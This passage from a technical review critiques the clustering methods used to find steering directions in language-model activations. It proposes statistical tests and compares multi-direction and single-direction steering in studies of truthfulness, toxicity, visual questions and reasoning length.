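Scaling the vectors to length 1 after subtracting the mean makes the problem much worse. Every vector in the example then becomes either +1 or −1 along the single direction, so a smooth cloud turns into two opposite clusters with no spread. Variation in other directions would weaken this effect, but the directions of vectors close to the mean would still depend mostly on noise.

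k-means can also miss a real group while splitting another one. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, give an example with 60 points in one long cloud and two points well away from it. With two clusters, k-means cuts the long cloud in half, because separating just two points would reduce the total squared distance much less.

### Choosing the number of clusters

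The elbow method, which Kayan and Zhang used, finds clusters in the bell-curve example too. The total squared distance falls to 36 per cent of its original value with two clusters, 19 per cent with three, 12 per cent with four and 8 per cent with five. The plot bends clearly at two or three, although the data contain no groups.

Schubert shows that elbow plots look much the same for three separate clusters, a single bell-shaped cloud and evenly scattered points. On the single cloud, eight formal versions of the elbow method gave between 3 and 21 clusters, depending on the version and the largest number allowed. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra clusters, correctly gave one. So did the gap statistic, which compares the fall in squared distance as clusters are added with the fall on simulated data without clusters. But on the evenly scattered points, the original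 BIC gave 9 clusters when the limit was 10 and 25 when the limit was 25, while a corrected version gave one.

The silhouette score compares each vector's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Researchers average this score over all the vectors and choose the k with the highest average. The score requires at least two clusters, so this method can never show that there is only one. On Schubert's single cloud, the highest average was at k = 3. The score can also be close to zero when the groups are real. For the two groups with noise in 4,096 dimensions, it is only 0.03, but it is about 0.95 on the first principal component.

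The number of clusters chosen by silhouette isn't necessarily the most useful for steering either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, clustered the activations of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Using the silhouette to choose the number of clusters at each head gave worse answers on all six models than a similar version that used equal numbers of positive and negative clusters.

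Another approach is to fit the clusters to some of the vectors and measure the fit on the rest. One way is to fit Gaussian mixtures, which describe the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, and calculate how probable each mixture makes the held-out vectors. This is better than measuring squared distance, because four centres give smaller distances than two even on new data from a single bell curve. One cloud is enough to describe that bell curve if it can stretch in any direction. A mixture whose clouds have to be round, such as a von Mises-Fisher mixture, may need several to cover a single stretched one. Fitting a freely stretching cloud in 4,096 dimensions requires estimating more than eight million numbers, so this is practical only after reducing the dimensions.

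Even with the right k, a low total distance doesn't guarantee the right clusters. Li and Cao (2026) point out in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering* that very different ways of dividing the data can have nearly the same total. They prove that a near-minimal total implies nearly correct clusters if the distance between any two centres is more than twice the largest distance from a vector to its own centre. In the noisy two-group example, the centres are 1 apart but the vectors lie about 3 from them, so the guarantee doesn't apply. On the first principal component, the largest distance is about 0.2, so the guarantee applies.

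### Starting directions that survive

When the data have little structure, the clusters can depend mainly on where the algorithm started. In *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) ran k-means on images of pure noise, using pictures of 12 mathematicians as the starting centres. After one round, the average of each cluster resembled the portrait it had started from. The algorithm had assigned each noise image to the portrait it happened to resemble most, and averaging the images in each cluster brought out these slight resemblances.

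Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means*, study the same effect for directions. They start with vectors spread evenly over the sphere and assume an unlimited supply of them. Each starting direction claims the region of the sphere closest to it and then moves to the middle of that region. With only two starting directions, the result can still move a long way. If they begin at right angles, one round turns each by 45 degrees, so that they end up opposite each other. With many starting directions, the regions are small and each direction barely moves. For K random starting directions in d dimensions, the average squared movement shrinks at least as fast as

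K^(−2/(d−1))

In three dimensions, 100 times as many clusters would reduce the typical movement about tenfold. A weak real signal has little effect on this movement, because a small κ changes the result of a round only in proportion to κ. In a simulation with 20 clusters and weak signals, the directions stayed close to where they started over repeated rounds.

The formula is of little use for activations, because in 4,096 dimensions the exponent is about −1/2,000. A more relevant result in the same paper is that each direction also stays close to where it started when the numbers of dimensions and clusters both grow, provided the starting directions are nearly at right angles and arranged symmetrically. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, though they don't meet the symmetry condition exactly.

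Whole difference vectors in a narrow cone are far from evenly spread, so their shared axis isn't a product of the starting directions. But their deviations from that axis may be close to evenly spread, and any separate reasoning strategies would have to be found in those deviations. Running the algorithm from many starting points shows whether the clusters depend on them. Wang and colleagues ran k-means ten times for each attention head and kept the run with the lowest total squared distance. This protects against a poor solution, but comparing all ten runs would have shown whether they agreed. In one version of the steering method that Makarov tested, changing only the random seed altered the steering as much as compressing the model's weights to four bits did.

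### Five tests

The tests below are in a sensible order for running them, since naming clusters is of little use if clustering would also find them in a single cloud of points. The last column gives the likely result for the bell-curve example, which has no groups.

| Test | Good sign | Bad sign | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian with the same covariance | Real clusters are much tighter than simulated ones | Simulated clusters are just as tight | Fails |
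| Resampling | The same questions stay together | Membership keeps changing | Passes |
| Held-out questions and another model | The same groups reappear | Groups appear in only one sample or model | Passes if the spread has a stable cause |
| Predicting clusters from the question's words | Words predict membership poorly | Words predict it nearly perfectly, which suggests subject matter | Depends on the cause |
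| Labelling with shuffled clusters | Only the real clusters get informative labels | Shuffled clusters get equally good labels | Can pass |

**Comparison with a single Gaussian.** SigClust tests whether two clusters are tighter than those k-means would find in data from a single Gaussian. As Keefe and Marron explain, it adds up the squared distances from each point to its own cluster centre, then divides by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. It then simulates 100 or 1,000 data sets from a single Gaussian with the same variances, runs k-means on each and recalculates the ratio. In the bell-curve example, both the real and the simulated ratios would be about 0.36, so the clusters would fail the test. For gene activity in 551 kidney tumours, the ratio was 11.8 standard deviations below the simulated average, which is strong evidence against a single Gaussian.

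A researcher can run the same simulation with nine clusters by drawing 7,470 vectors with the mean and covariance of the GSM8K difference vectors, clustering them and measuring the angles between the centres. If those angles were also between 8 and 22 degrees, the published angles would not be evidence of separate groups. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends SigClust to a series of splits, each with its own test.

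SigClust tests whether the data are Gaussian. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) warns that a single cloud with another shape, such as an even spread or one with many extreme values, may therefore not count as one cluster. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) instead compares the data with a single-peaked distribution that needn't be Gaussian. SigClust can also miss small groups. Three of the kidney tumours lay well apart from the rest, but SigClust couldn't confirm them as a group because they contributed almost nothing to the total squared distance. Keefe and Marron's weighted version, which gives small clusters more influence, found strong support for them. When the data have thousands of dimensions, it also helps to reduce that number first, as in a variant that *Consistency of Lloyd's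 Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes.

Easier comparisons can be misleading. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compares the silhouette score of its clusters with the scores of 200 random groupings of the same sizes. But k-means groups nearby vectors, so it would beat random groupings even on a single cloud. In the bell-curve example, a random split would have a ratio close to 1 instead of 0.36. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the clusters among its steering vectors for different languages with random vectors, which were all nearly at right angles to one another and formed no meaningful groups. This shows that the languages' vectors are related, but a smooth spread would also pass the test.

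Resampling tests stability by clustering many random halves of the data and using the adjusted Rand index to check whether the same questions stay together. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because data without separate groups can also pass. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (2018) proves that only one set of k centres is best for a symmetric distribution with a single peak of a suitable kind, such as the bell curve. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the conditions under which k-means settles on such a set as the sample grows, and they don't require the data to contain separate groups. In the bell-curve example, two separate samples of 1,000 vectors would give boundaries so close together that about 98 per cent of vectors would fall on the same side of both.

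Clusters found in one half of the questions should also appear in the other half. To check this, researchers can cluster each half separately, use each set of centres to sort a third set of questions, and compare the results. They can't compare centres directly between models, because the activations have different coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. Instead, they can compare which questions end up together. If two models group the same questions, the clusters aren't specific to one model, but the cause could still be the questions' topic, length or difficulty.

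Another test is to try to predict a question's cluster from its words alone. The predictor should be simple, for example one based on word counts and question length, because the two prompts fully determine the difference vector at the last prompt token, and a powerful enough predictor could always recover the cluster from the text. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the largest cluster. Word counts would probably predict Kayan and Zhang's BIG-Bench clusters very well, since those clusters largely matched the separate tasks. Subject matter would then be enough to explain the clusters, although they could still reflect differences in strategy.

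People find patterns even in random groups, so any labelling exercise should include random groups. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) sorted 38,639 Twitter profiles into ten clusters by several methods and also at random. They asked 39 people, and ChatGPT 39 times, to name clusters from their ten most common words and 20 sample profiles. Labellers could write "None" if no name fitted, because otherwise they would have to invent a name even for a random group.

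A label can also fit its cluster but be too vague to distinguish it from the others. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) notes that this can happen when language models label one cluster at a time, as they usually do. A stricter test is to give a second model only the labels and ask it to place new questions in the right clusters. With nine clusters of equal size, random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

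An intruder test does not use labels. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to pick out the sentence that came from a different cluster, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. It succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when the other sentences came from near their cluster's centre and the intruder came from a random cluster, but 72.4 per cent of the time when the other sentences were random members of their cluster and the intruder came from the nearest cluster. Showing only the most typical examples therefore makes clusters look more distinct than they are.

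Researchers can also leave clusters unnamed until they know when the clusters occur. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* refers to clusters by number in its main analysis and compares how often each one appears at a change of decision and at shuffled points in the same decision. The same clusters were more common at changes of decision whether the agent's choice improved or got worse, so they seem to reflect a change of mind in general. A label such as "correcting a mistake" would have fitted only half of the cases.

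### Telling ways of solving from topics

Clusters can pass all of these tests and still reflect topics. To separate topic from method, a researcher needs problems in which the two vary independently:

| | Suppose they are all one kind | Work backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 20 chickens and rabbits have 56 legs. How many are rabbits? | A farmer sells half her rabbits, then three more, and has five left. How many did she start with? |
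| Tickets | 20 tickets, some at $2 and some at $4, cost $56. How many cost $4? | A theatre sells half its tickets, then three more, and has five left. How many did it start with? |

The problems in the left-hand column can be solved by supposing that all 20 are chickens or cheap tickets, which gives 40. That is 16 too few, and each rabbit or expensive ticket adds two, so there must be eight of them. Clusters should match the columns if they reflect the solution method and the rows if they reflect the topic. They could also match the columns because of wording, since "half" and "left" appear only in the right-hand column, so each cell should contain many problems with varied phrasing.

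With only two clusters, k-means may find the topics and miss a real effect of method. Suppose that, after subtracting the shared mean, topic moves each vector by 0.3 in one direction or its opposite, and method moves it by 0.2 along a perpendicular line. The best two clusters match the topics exactly, although method accounts for 31 per cent of each deviation's squared length. A more direct test is to subtract the average difference vector for one method from the average for the other, separately for animals and tickets. If both results point the same way, the model represents something about the method that doesn't depend on the topic. The next step is to check whether that direction also separates the methods in a new topic, such as journeys.

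The researcher also has to confirm which method the model uses, since the chickens and rabbits problem could also be solved with a pair of equations. One way is to sample 20 solutions per problem and keep only the problems where at least 18 use the intended method.

Comparing different ways the model solves the same problem is a stricter test, because the question text stays the same. The difference vector at the last prompt token is also the same for every solution, so researchers would have to record activations during the solution instead. There, phrases such as "let x be" could separate the methods by vocabulary alone. Researchers could reduce this confound by comparing solutions that use the same method in different words.

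*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* uses a language model to judge whether the problems in a cluster share an approach, and shows it the written solutions as well as the problems. The criteria, set in advance, require the model to judge at least 60 per cent of real clusters coherent and at most 20 per cent of control groups, with a gap of at least 40 percentage points between the two. But each control group is five examples drawn at random from other clusters, so it will usually mix topics as well as approaches. A cluster of age problems that all happen to use equations could therefore be judged coherent because of its topic. Control groups with a single topic but mixed approaches would make the test much more demanding.

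## Whether steering with several directions works better than with one

Steering can test whether the differences between clusters affect a model's behaviour, which angles and labels can't. If they do, steering each input with its own cluster's direction should work better than steering every input with the mean direction at the same strength.

Better steering with several directions wouldn't prove that there are separate groups. In the earlier example of a single bell curve cut in two, the nearer centre matches an input's difference vector better than the overall mean does, so steering might improve even without groups. Groups could also exist without improving steering, because they could reflect something real that has no effect on the behaviour, such as topic.

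### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should add vectors of the same length at the same layer and token positions. Differing vectors partly cancel when averaged, as Braun notes, so cluster averages tend to be longer than the overall mean. Without rescaling, steering with several directions may have a larger effect simply because its vectors are longer. It is also useful to adjust the strengths until both methods have the same effect, then compare how much each degrades the text.

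A fair comparison also gives both methods the same amount of tuning. Robertson and colleagues gave each search 50 trials over all layers and nine strengths. Many neighbouring settings worked well for some concepts, but for others a small change of layer or strength ruined the result. In those cases, a method that tries more settings is more likely to find one that works.

Finally, steering with clusters needs a control. Dividing the training examples at random is a weak one, because the averages of large random groups all lie close to the overall mean. A stronger control places each cluster centre in a random direction from the mean, at its original distance. Another gives each input the real direction from a wrong cluster. Replacing all the chosen directions with their average is also a useful test, since the clustered method may only have found a better single direction than the mean.

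Four studies from September to November 2026 used directions chosen according to the input. Wang and colleagues used IDEEA to steer models towards truthful answers. In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) steered models that answer questions about images. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) steered individual steps of reasoning. Makarov tried to make models less toxic.

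| | Single direction for comparison | Equal strength | Equal tuning | Control for the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | In some of the best settings | No, 45 settings against 9 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No, strengths tuned separately | No, layer chosen for MAST | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | – | – | Directions from the wrong region |
| Makarov | Yes | Yes, and also at equal toxicity | Same layer and fixed strengths | A nearly constant vector from the same clusters |

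### Truthful and untruthful answers

IDEEA builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers the attention heads where a linear probe best separates truthful from untruthful answers. ITI adds one difference-of-means vector at each of these heads. IDEEA instead groups the activations for truthful answers into two to six clusters, does the same for untruthful answers, and pairs the clusters. Each pair gives a direction from the centre of the untruthful cluster to the centre of the truthful one.

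One version of IDEEA finds the centre nearest to a new activation and uses the direction from that centre's pair. The other, min-perp, uses the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, which is meant to change the activation's meaning as little as possible.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and combined truthfulness and informativeness in one score. Min-perp raised this score by an average of 34.2 per cent over the unsteered models, and the nearest-cluster version raised it by 28.5 per cent. The strongest baseline, SEA, which projects activations instead of adding a vector, raised it by 17.4 per cent, and ITI raised it by 16.2 per cent.

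Min-perp's lead over SEA depends on one model, Gemma 2 2B. That model started from a very low score, 0.279, which min-perp raised to 0.572 and SEA slightly reduced. Without it, min-perp's average gain is 20 per cent and SEA's is 21 per cent.

ITI is the more relevant comparison, because it uses a single direction at each head. Min-perp beat it on four models and lost narrowly on two:

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | Min-perp |
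|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 |

The largest gap is on Llama 2, where ITI made the model worse. Another single-direction method, which adds a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at one layer, reached 0.757 on the same model. So a single direction applied in a better place achieved most of what IDEEA did.

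IDEEA also had five times as many settings to choose from, because it tried five different numbers of clusters for each combination of strength and number of heads. Wang and colleagues chose the settings on four fifths of the test questions and scored them on the rest. Using separate questions keeps lucky choices from inflating the scores, but IDEEA's larger search could still find a better setting.

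On each of four models, ITI and the nearest-cluster version of IDEEA worked best with the same number of heads and the same strength. IDEEA scored higher on all four, by 22 points out of 100 on Llama 2 and by 2.5 to 5 points on the others. If both methods scaled their vectors in the same way, strength doesn't explain these gaps. The smaller gaps could still come from the extra search, because these scores were measured on the same questions used to pick the settings.

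Comparing min-perp with ITI at the same strength setting raises a separate problem, because min-perp chooses the vector closest to parallel with the activation and so turns it less. Adding a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 4 turns the activation by 14 degrees if the two are at right angles, but not at all if they are parallel. It would be fairer to compare min-perp with a single direction that turned the activations by the same amount.

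Most of the improvement was in informativeness. Averaged over the six models, min-perp raised the share of informative answers by 12 percentage points and the share of truthful answers by 3. On Llama 2, refusals fell from 36.5 to 8.1 per cent of answers, while the truthful share fell slightly, from 93.7 to 92.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness has several modes, including refusal, and that choosing a direction for each input keeps the model out of the refusal mode. A single direction that discouraged refusals might have the same effect, but they didn't test one.

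Agreement among IDEEA's directions isn't evidence of a natural cone, because IDEEA selects for it. With five truthful and five untruthful clusters, there are 120 ways to pair them, and IDEEA picks the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose the truthful centres are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the untruthful ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). IDEEA would pick the pairing that gives the direction (1, 0) twice, with a cosine of 1. The other pairing gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6.

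Selecting for agreement seemed to help, though. When Wang and colleagues dropped the pairing and used the nearest truthful and nearest untruthful centre for each input, the average score fell from about 0.73 to 0.70. When they also chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, it fell to 0.66, the same as ITI's average. So the version that relied most on the data to define the clusters did no better on average than ITI, which uses one direction per head.

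On other tasks, the better version of IDEEA varied. In tests on Llama 3 8B, min-perp turned left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent for the best single direction. On toxic prompts, min-perp and ITI each produced 79 per cent safe responses, while the nearest-cluster version produced 85 per cent. The clusters might reflect the subject of the question or the style of the answer, and without a comparison with random clusters, it is unclear whether their content matters.

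### Questions about images

MAST uses individual examples instead of cluster averages. Chen and colleagues took 128 example questions for each of four visual tasks: the relative position of objects, counting, distance and depth. They ran the model on each question with a correct answer and again with an incorrect one, averaged the activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other to get one difference vector per example.

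They then used k-medoids to divide the examples within each task into five groups, based on the activation at the last token of the question. This gave 20 central examples, or medoids, in total. For a new question, MAST finds the three medoids whose activations are most similar to the question's and combines their difference vectors, after some smoothing within each group.

On LLaVA-v1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, average accuracy rose from 50.9 to 68.0 per cent. The gains were 26 percentage points for depth, 19 for relative position, 16 for distance and 6 for counting. On Qwen2-VL 7B, average accuracy rose from 77.4 to 80.8 per cent.

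Strength alone is unlikely to explain MAST's result, because a random direction of matched length reached only 52.3 per cent on LLaVA. Chen and colleagues also tuned the strength of several other methods, trying five values for each. But they chose the layer by MAST's accuracy, and that layer may not suit the other methods. The difference-of-means vector for all four tasks was a very weak baseline, since it reached only 49.7 per cent, less than the random direction.

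Routing by task could explain much of the gain. The nearest medoid came from the right task for 77 per cent of test questions, so MAST could usually steer a depth question with vectors from depth questions. The study did not test a single mean vector for each task, chosen by the same routing, which would show whether the five groups within a task add anything. Its version with a single cluster scored 39.5 per cent, but relied on one example's noisy vector.

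Much smaller groups also improved accuracy on the questions set aside for tuning, from 67.7 per cent with five medoids per task to 72.9 per cent with 64. With 128 examples per task, each of the 64 medoids represented about two examples, so the method was close to looking up the most similar question. Chen and colleagues kept five medoids because using 64 reduced accuracy on distance from 43 to 21 per cent.

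Such a lookup might transfer the answer itself. The questions are multiple choice, and each difference vector compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, so a vector from an example whose correct option was A might push the model towards A on a similar question. When Chen and colleagues built vectors from instructions to use or ignore the image, without any answers, accuracy fell to 22.0 per cent, against 47.3 per cent without steering. This is consistent with answer transfer, but they kept the same settings, which may have been wrong for the new vectors. Repeating the main experiment with the options in both orders would be a better test.

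### Scattered examples and closely aligned averages

The medoids' difference vectors pointed in very different directions. The average cosine between them was 0.03 for the distance task and 0.36 for the counting task, and their average cosine with the task's mean ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that the clusters conflict. Kayan and Zhang's cluster centres, by contrast, were only 8 to 22 degrees apart.

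These results are compatible because a medoid is one example's vector, while a k-means centre is the average of hundreds. The table applies the earlier averaging formula to the medoids' cosines, assuming that the examples in a task share one direction and otherwise differ at random, and that the groups are random.

| Task | Cosine between individual vectors | Angle between individual vectors | Angle between averages of 26 | Angle between averages of 830 |
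|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.03 | 88° | 64° | 16° |
| Depth | 0.06 | 87° | 53° | 12° |
| Relative position | 0.22 | 77° | 28° | 5° |
| Counting | 0.36 | 69° | 21° | 4° |

MAST clusters contain 26 examples on average, and GSM8K clusters contain 830. So individual vectors as scattered as those for distance could produce averages 16 degrees apart, well inside the range that Kayan and Zhang reported. The models, tasks and prompts were different, and the cosines come from only five medoids per task, so the 16 degrees is a possibility, not an estimate for GSM8K.

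The calculation also doesn't prove that MAST's clusters are random. If the clusters had different directions, their averages would still differ however many examples each contained. MAST computes the average difference vector of every cluster, so comparing those averages across two halves of the data would help show whether the clusters are random.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the vectors within a cluster vary in very few directions, because 17 of the 4,096 possible directions were always enough to cover 90 per cent of the variation. This is weak evidence of simple structure, because 26 vectors can vary around their mean in at most 25 directions, and up to 17 of those were needed.

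### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues used two rounds of clustering to build directions for reasoning models from 200 maths problems. As the model solved the problems, they found the points between steps where it was most uncertain about the next token. At each point they sampled 32 possible next steps, removed near-duplicates, and had GPT-5.6 judge which made progress. To get the difference vectors, they subtracted the average activation for the unproductive steps from the activation for each productive one.

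The first round sorted the partial solutions into 8 to 10 regions by their last-token activations. The second sorted the difference vectors within each region into 4 to 8 clusters, whose averages became steering vectors of length 1. When the model becomes uncertain during a new problem, the method finds the nearest region, picks one of its vectors at random and adds it throughout the next step. The strength rises with the model's uncertainty.

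Steering Qwen3-8B with several directions raised the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts from 75.2 to 81.9 per cent across six maths benchmarks. The average success rate of a single attempt rose from 67.6 to 71.0 per cent. The method also beat four other ways of making attempts more varied or accurate, such as changing the prompt or the sampling temperature. None of those four steered with a single vector, however, so the gains don't show that several directions work better than one.

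One ablation comes closer to the question. Zhang and colleagues kept the same steering vectors but shuffled the regions, so that a partial solution usually received a vector meant for another region. On Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the success rate over four attempts by 5.04 per cent, the largest drop in any of their ablations. The published averages over nine benchmarks put the result in context:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Solved at least once in four attempts |
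|---|---|
| Unsteered | 63.1% |
| Steered with shuffled regions | 66.5% |
| Steered with matched regions | 70.1% |

So roughly half of the gain remained when the regions were wrong. That half could come from a direction that all the vectors share, or from disturbing the model at uncertain points, which makes the four attempts more varied. Testing random vectors of the same length would help distinguish these two explanations.

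The other half of the gain depended on matching the vectors to their regions. If all the vectors had been within a few degrees of each other, shuffling them would have made little difference, so this is some evidence against a very narrow cone here. The angles between the vectors would be a more direct check, but the published results don't include them. The regions could also correspond to branches of mathematics or to early and late stages of a solution, and routing by either might work just as well.

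Another ablation replaced the several vectors in each region with their sum, and the model did worse. This seems to favour using several directions, but using one vector per region also makes the attempts more alike, which can lower the score when only the best of four attempts counts. The model also did worse on single attempts, so the loss of variety probably isn't the whole explanation. But unless Zhang and colleagues scaled the sum back to length 1, it also changed the activations much more than each original vector did.

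### Equal strength and a constant vector

CHaRS, the paired-cluster method that Makarov tested, moves each activation along a mixture of the directions from toxic to non-toxic clusters. Directions from clusters closer to the activation get more weight. The tests used two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B, and 3,000 prompts likely to produce toxic text.

CHaRS behaved almost exactly like difference-of-means steering when run with the four clusters in its released code. When both methods steered every layer, toxicity and fluency were statistically equivalent in all eight tests. When they steered one layer at strength 2, they produced identical continuations for about half of the prompts. The cluster centres were averages over whole texts, and they were close together and far from any single token. Every token was therefore about equally far from all the centres and received nearly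 the same mixture of the four directions, which is almost the same as steering with one direction.

Makarov then built a more selective version, which used 32 clusters of individual tokens and gave most of the weight to the nearest clusters. At strength 3, it left 39 per cent less toxicity than difference-of-means steering on Gemma and 61 per cent less on Granite. The number of toxic continuations fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly. The result held on Granite with two other toxicity classifiers, but on Gemma with only one of them.

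The selective version produced more fluent text than difference-of-means steering at equal toxicity, so its advantage doesn't come only from stronger steering. Difference-of-means steering needed strengths of about 3.7 and 4.4 to reach the same toxicity. The selective version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, was then 7 per cent lower on Gemma and 12.5 per cent lower on Granite.

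But a nearly constant vector also did well. It came from the same 32 clusters, without weighting them by size and with almost equal weight on all of them for every token. The percentages show how much less toxicity each version left than difference-of-means steering did:

| | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective version | 16% | 39% | 29% | 61% |
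| Nearly constant vector | 22% | 30% | 14% | 29% |

The mean is not the best single direction for reducing toxicity. On Gemma, the constant vector produces most of the gain at strength 3 and outperforms the selective version at strength 2. On Granite, treating tokens differently seems to matter more, since the selective version left about 45 per cent less toxicity than the constant vector at strength 3.

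Even on Granite, the improvement may not come from using several directions. The selective version steered punctuation and function words less strongly than difference-of-means steering did, and words common in toxic comments at least as strongly, so both strength and direction varied from token to token. Using the same strengths with one direction for every token would separate the two effects, but Makarov didn't run that test.

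## Comparing reasoning directions found by different methods

Kayan and Zhang found their narrow cone by adding the same kind of request to every question. If a model has a single axis for reasoning, researchers who look for it without that request should find nearly the same direction. But "reasoning" can mean starting to write out the working, continuing for a long time, making particular moves such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty, or reasoning correctly. A model often does one of these without the others. For example, it can reason for pages and still get the answer wrong. Most of the evidence comes from thinking models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering.

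### Reasoning at length

Thinking models usually write more when a problem is harder. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause in the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model has written any of it. They used maths problems with five levels of difficulty and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one of these models, a linear probe on the activations predicted how many tokens of reasoning would follow, with a correlation of 0.84. To find a direction, they averaged the activations for each level and subtracted the average for the easiest:

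rᵢ = mᵢ − m₁

This gives four vectors, one for each difficulty level from 2 to 5. At the layer where they were most similar, the cosine similarities between them were around 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, and the average stayed above 0.9 across layers. The vectors differed mainly in length, which increased with difficulty roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens the problems needed.

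Some of this agreement comes from subtracting the same m₁ every time. Suppose each level moved the average by the same distance, at right angles to all the earlier moves. The four vectors would still have an average cosine of 0.70, because each later vector includes all the moves in the earlier ones. A cosine of 0.99 is well above that, so the averages lie close to a single line. A stricter test would compare the moves between neighbouring levels, such as m₃ − m₂ and m₅ − m₄. As with cluster centres, averages can also agree closely when individual questions don't.

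Adding the average of the four vectors made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them stop sooner. The length of the final answer didn't change. Much of the effect seems to come from the token that marks the end of the reasoning, since subtracting the vector made that token more likely. Subtracting the vector also tended to lower accuracy, while adding it raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks by about 0.5 to 2.4 points.

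Difficulty and length rise together in these data, so the vectors could represent either. Comparing equally difficult problems that led to reasoning of different lengths would help separate the two.

Steering can change the length of a model's reasoning without much effect on accuracy. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes steering activations towards or away from the region they approach as the model finishes reasoning. Moderate steering smoothly shortened or prolonged the reasoning, and at the lower strengths accuracy changed by around 1 per cent. At high strengths, the extra text no longer reflected useful reasoning.

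A length direction still depends on the wording used to find it. *VERS* (2026) edits written explanations of a model's activations to build directions that shorten its output. These directions cut the average output from about 2,160 tokens to between 1,240 and 1,340, while a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. Directions built from different reasoning traces, positions and averaging rules were nearly parallel. But directions from five paraphrases of one template had an average cosine of only 0.754, or 41 degrees, nearly twice the widest angle in Kayan and Zhang's cone.

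### Backtracking, uncertainty and confidence

Venhoff and colleagues used the method that produced their backtracking vector to find vectors for three other behaviours: expressing uncertainty, testing an example and bringing in outside knowledge. They used GPT-4o to label the passages in 500 reasoning chains, and took the average activation over the whole dataset as the baseline for every behaviour. On 50 new tasks, steering with these vectors generally worked as it did for backtracking.

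Most of the vectors had low cosine similarity with one another, but the vectors for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderate positive similarity. Venhoff and colleagues give the values only in a heatmap. They conclude that the behaviours mostly have distinct directions.

This is weak evidence against a shared reasoning axis, because subtracting the average over all the reasoning removes whatever the passages have in common. Suppose three kinds of passage have average activations of (10, 1, 0), (10, −0.5, 0.87) and (10, −0.5, −0.87), while direct answers average (0, 0, 0). If we subtract the direct answers, the three vectors are about 10 degrees apart. If we subtract the average of the three passages, (10, 0, 0), they are 120 degrees apart. The same activations would look like a narrow cone in the first comparison and like three unrelated behaviours in the second. To look for a shared axis,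 Venhoff and colleagues could instead subtract the activations for direct answers to the same tasks.

The similarity between the uncertainty and backtracking vectors is more informative, because this choice of baseline tends to lower cosine similarities. But it may partly come from the passages being next to each other. Models often express doubt just before they backtrack, and the average for each move includes the token before the passage starts. The backtracking vector may therefore include some activations from the end of a passage expressing uncertainty.

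Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared backtracking vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and from a thinking model that DeepSeek made by training Llama further. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and took activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the thinking model backtracked. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is an angle of about 42 degrees. Either vector made the thinking model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither made the base Llama model backtrack.

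The original model therefore already had something close to the backtracking direction, but didn't use it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that this direction is one of several that contribute to backtracking. The direction was often present when the thinking model didn't backtrack, and sometimes absent when it did.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) used confidence to study when three thinking models, each with 32 billion parameters, stop reasoning. These models typically propose the same answer several times before they stop. After each proposal, they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's rating. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings,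 and a commitment direction by subtracting the activations at earlier proposals from those at the final one.

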